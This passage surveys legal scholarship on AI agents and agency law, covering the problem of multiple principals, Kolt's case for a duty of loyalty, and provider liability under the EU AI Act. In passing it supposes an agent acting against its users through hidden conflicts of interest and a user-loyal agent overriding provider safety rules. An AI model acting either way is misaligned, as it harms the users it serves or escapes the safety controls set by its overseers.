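Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents are not legal agents in most current settings. The law assumes one principal who controls one agent, whereas the model's trainer, its host, the application developer and the user all influence what an AI agent does. The law also relies on the threat of liability to deter the agent, but an AI agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose. They add that an agent completely loyal to the user could be dangerous, because it would ignore the provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to.

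Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sees more use for the duty of loyalty. Users may not know that a conflict of interest exists, and they can't write instructions that anticipate every way an agent might act against them. A general duty would cover cases nobody foresaw. Kolt accepts that applying the duty to AI is difficult and compares the task to the alignment problem.

Lawmakers could instead place duties on the companies that build and run these agents. Cheong and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which assigns different obligations to providers, deployers and distributors. They also suggest making companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, or requiring the company that holds the evidence to show it was not responsible. A court applying divided duties would need to know whether a bad purchase came from the model's training, the developer's system prompt or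 the user's own request. Cheong and colleagues note that developers currently design AI systems' records for debugging.
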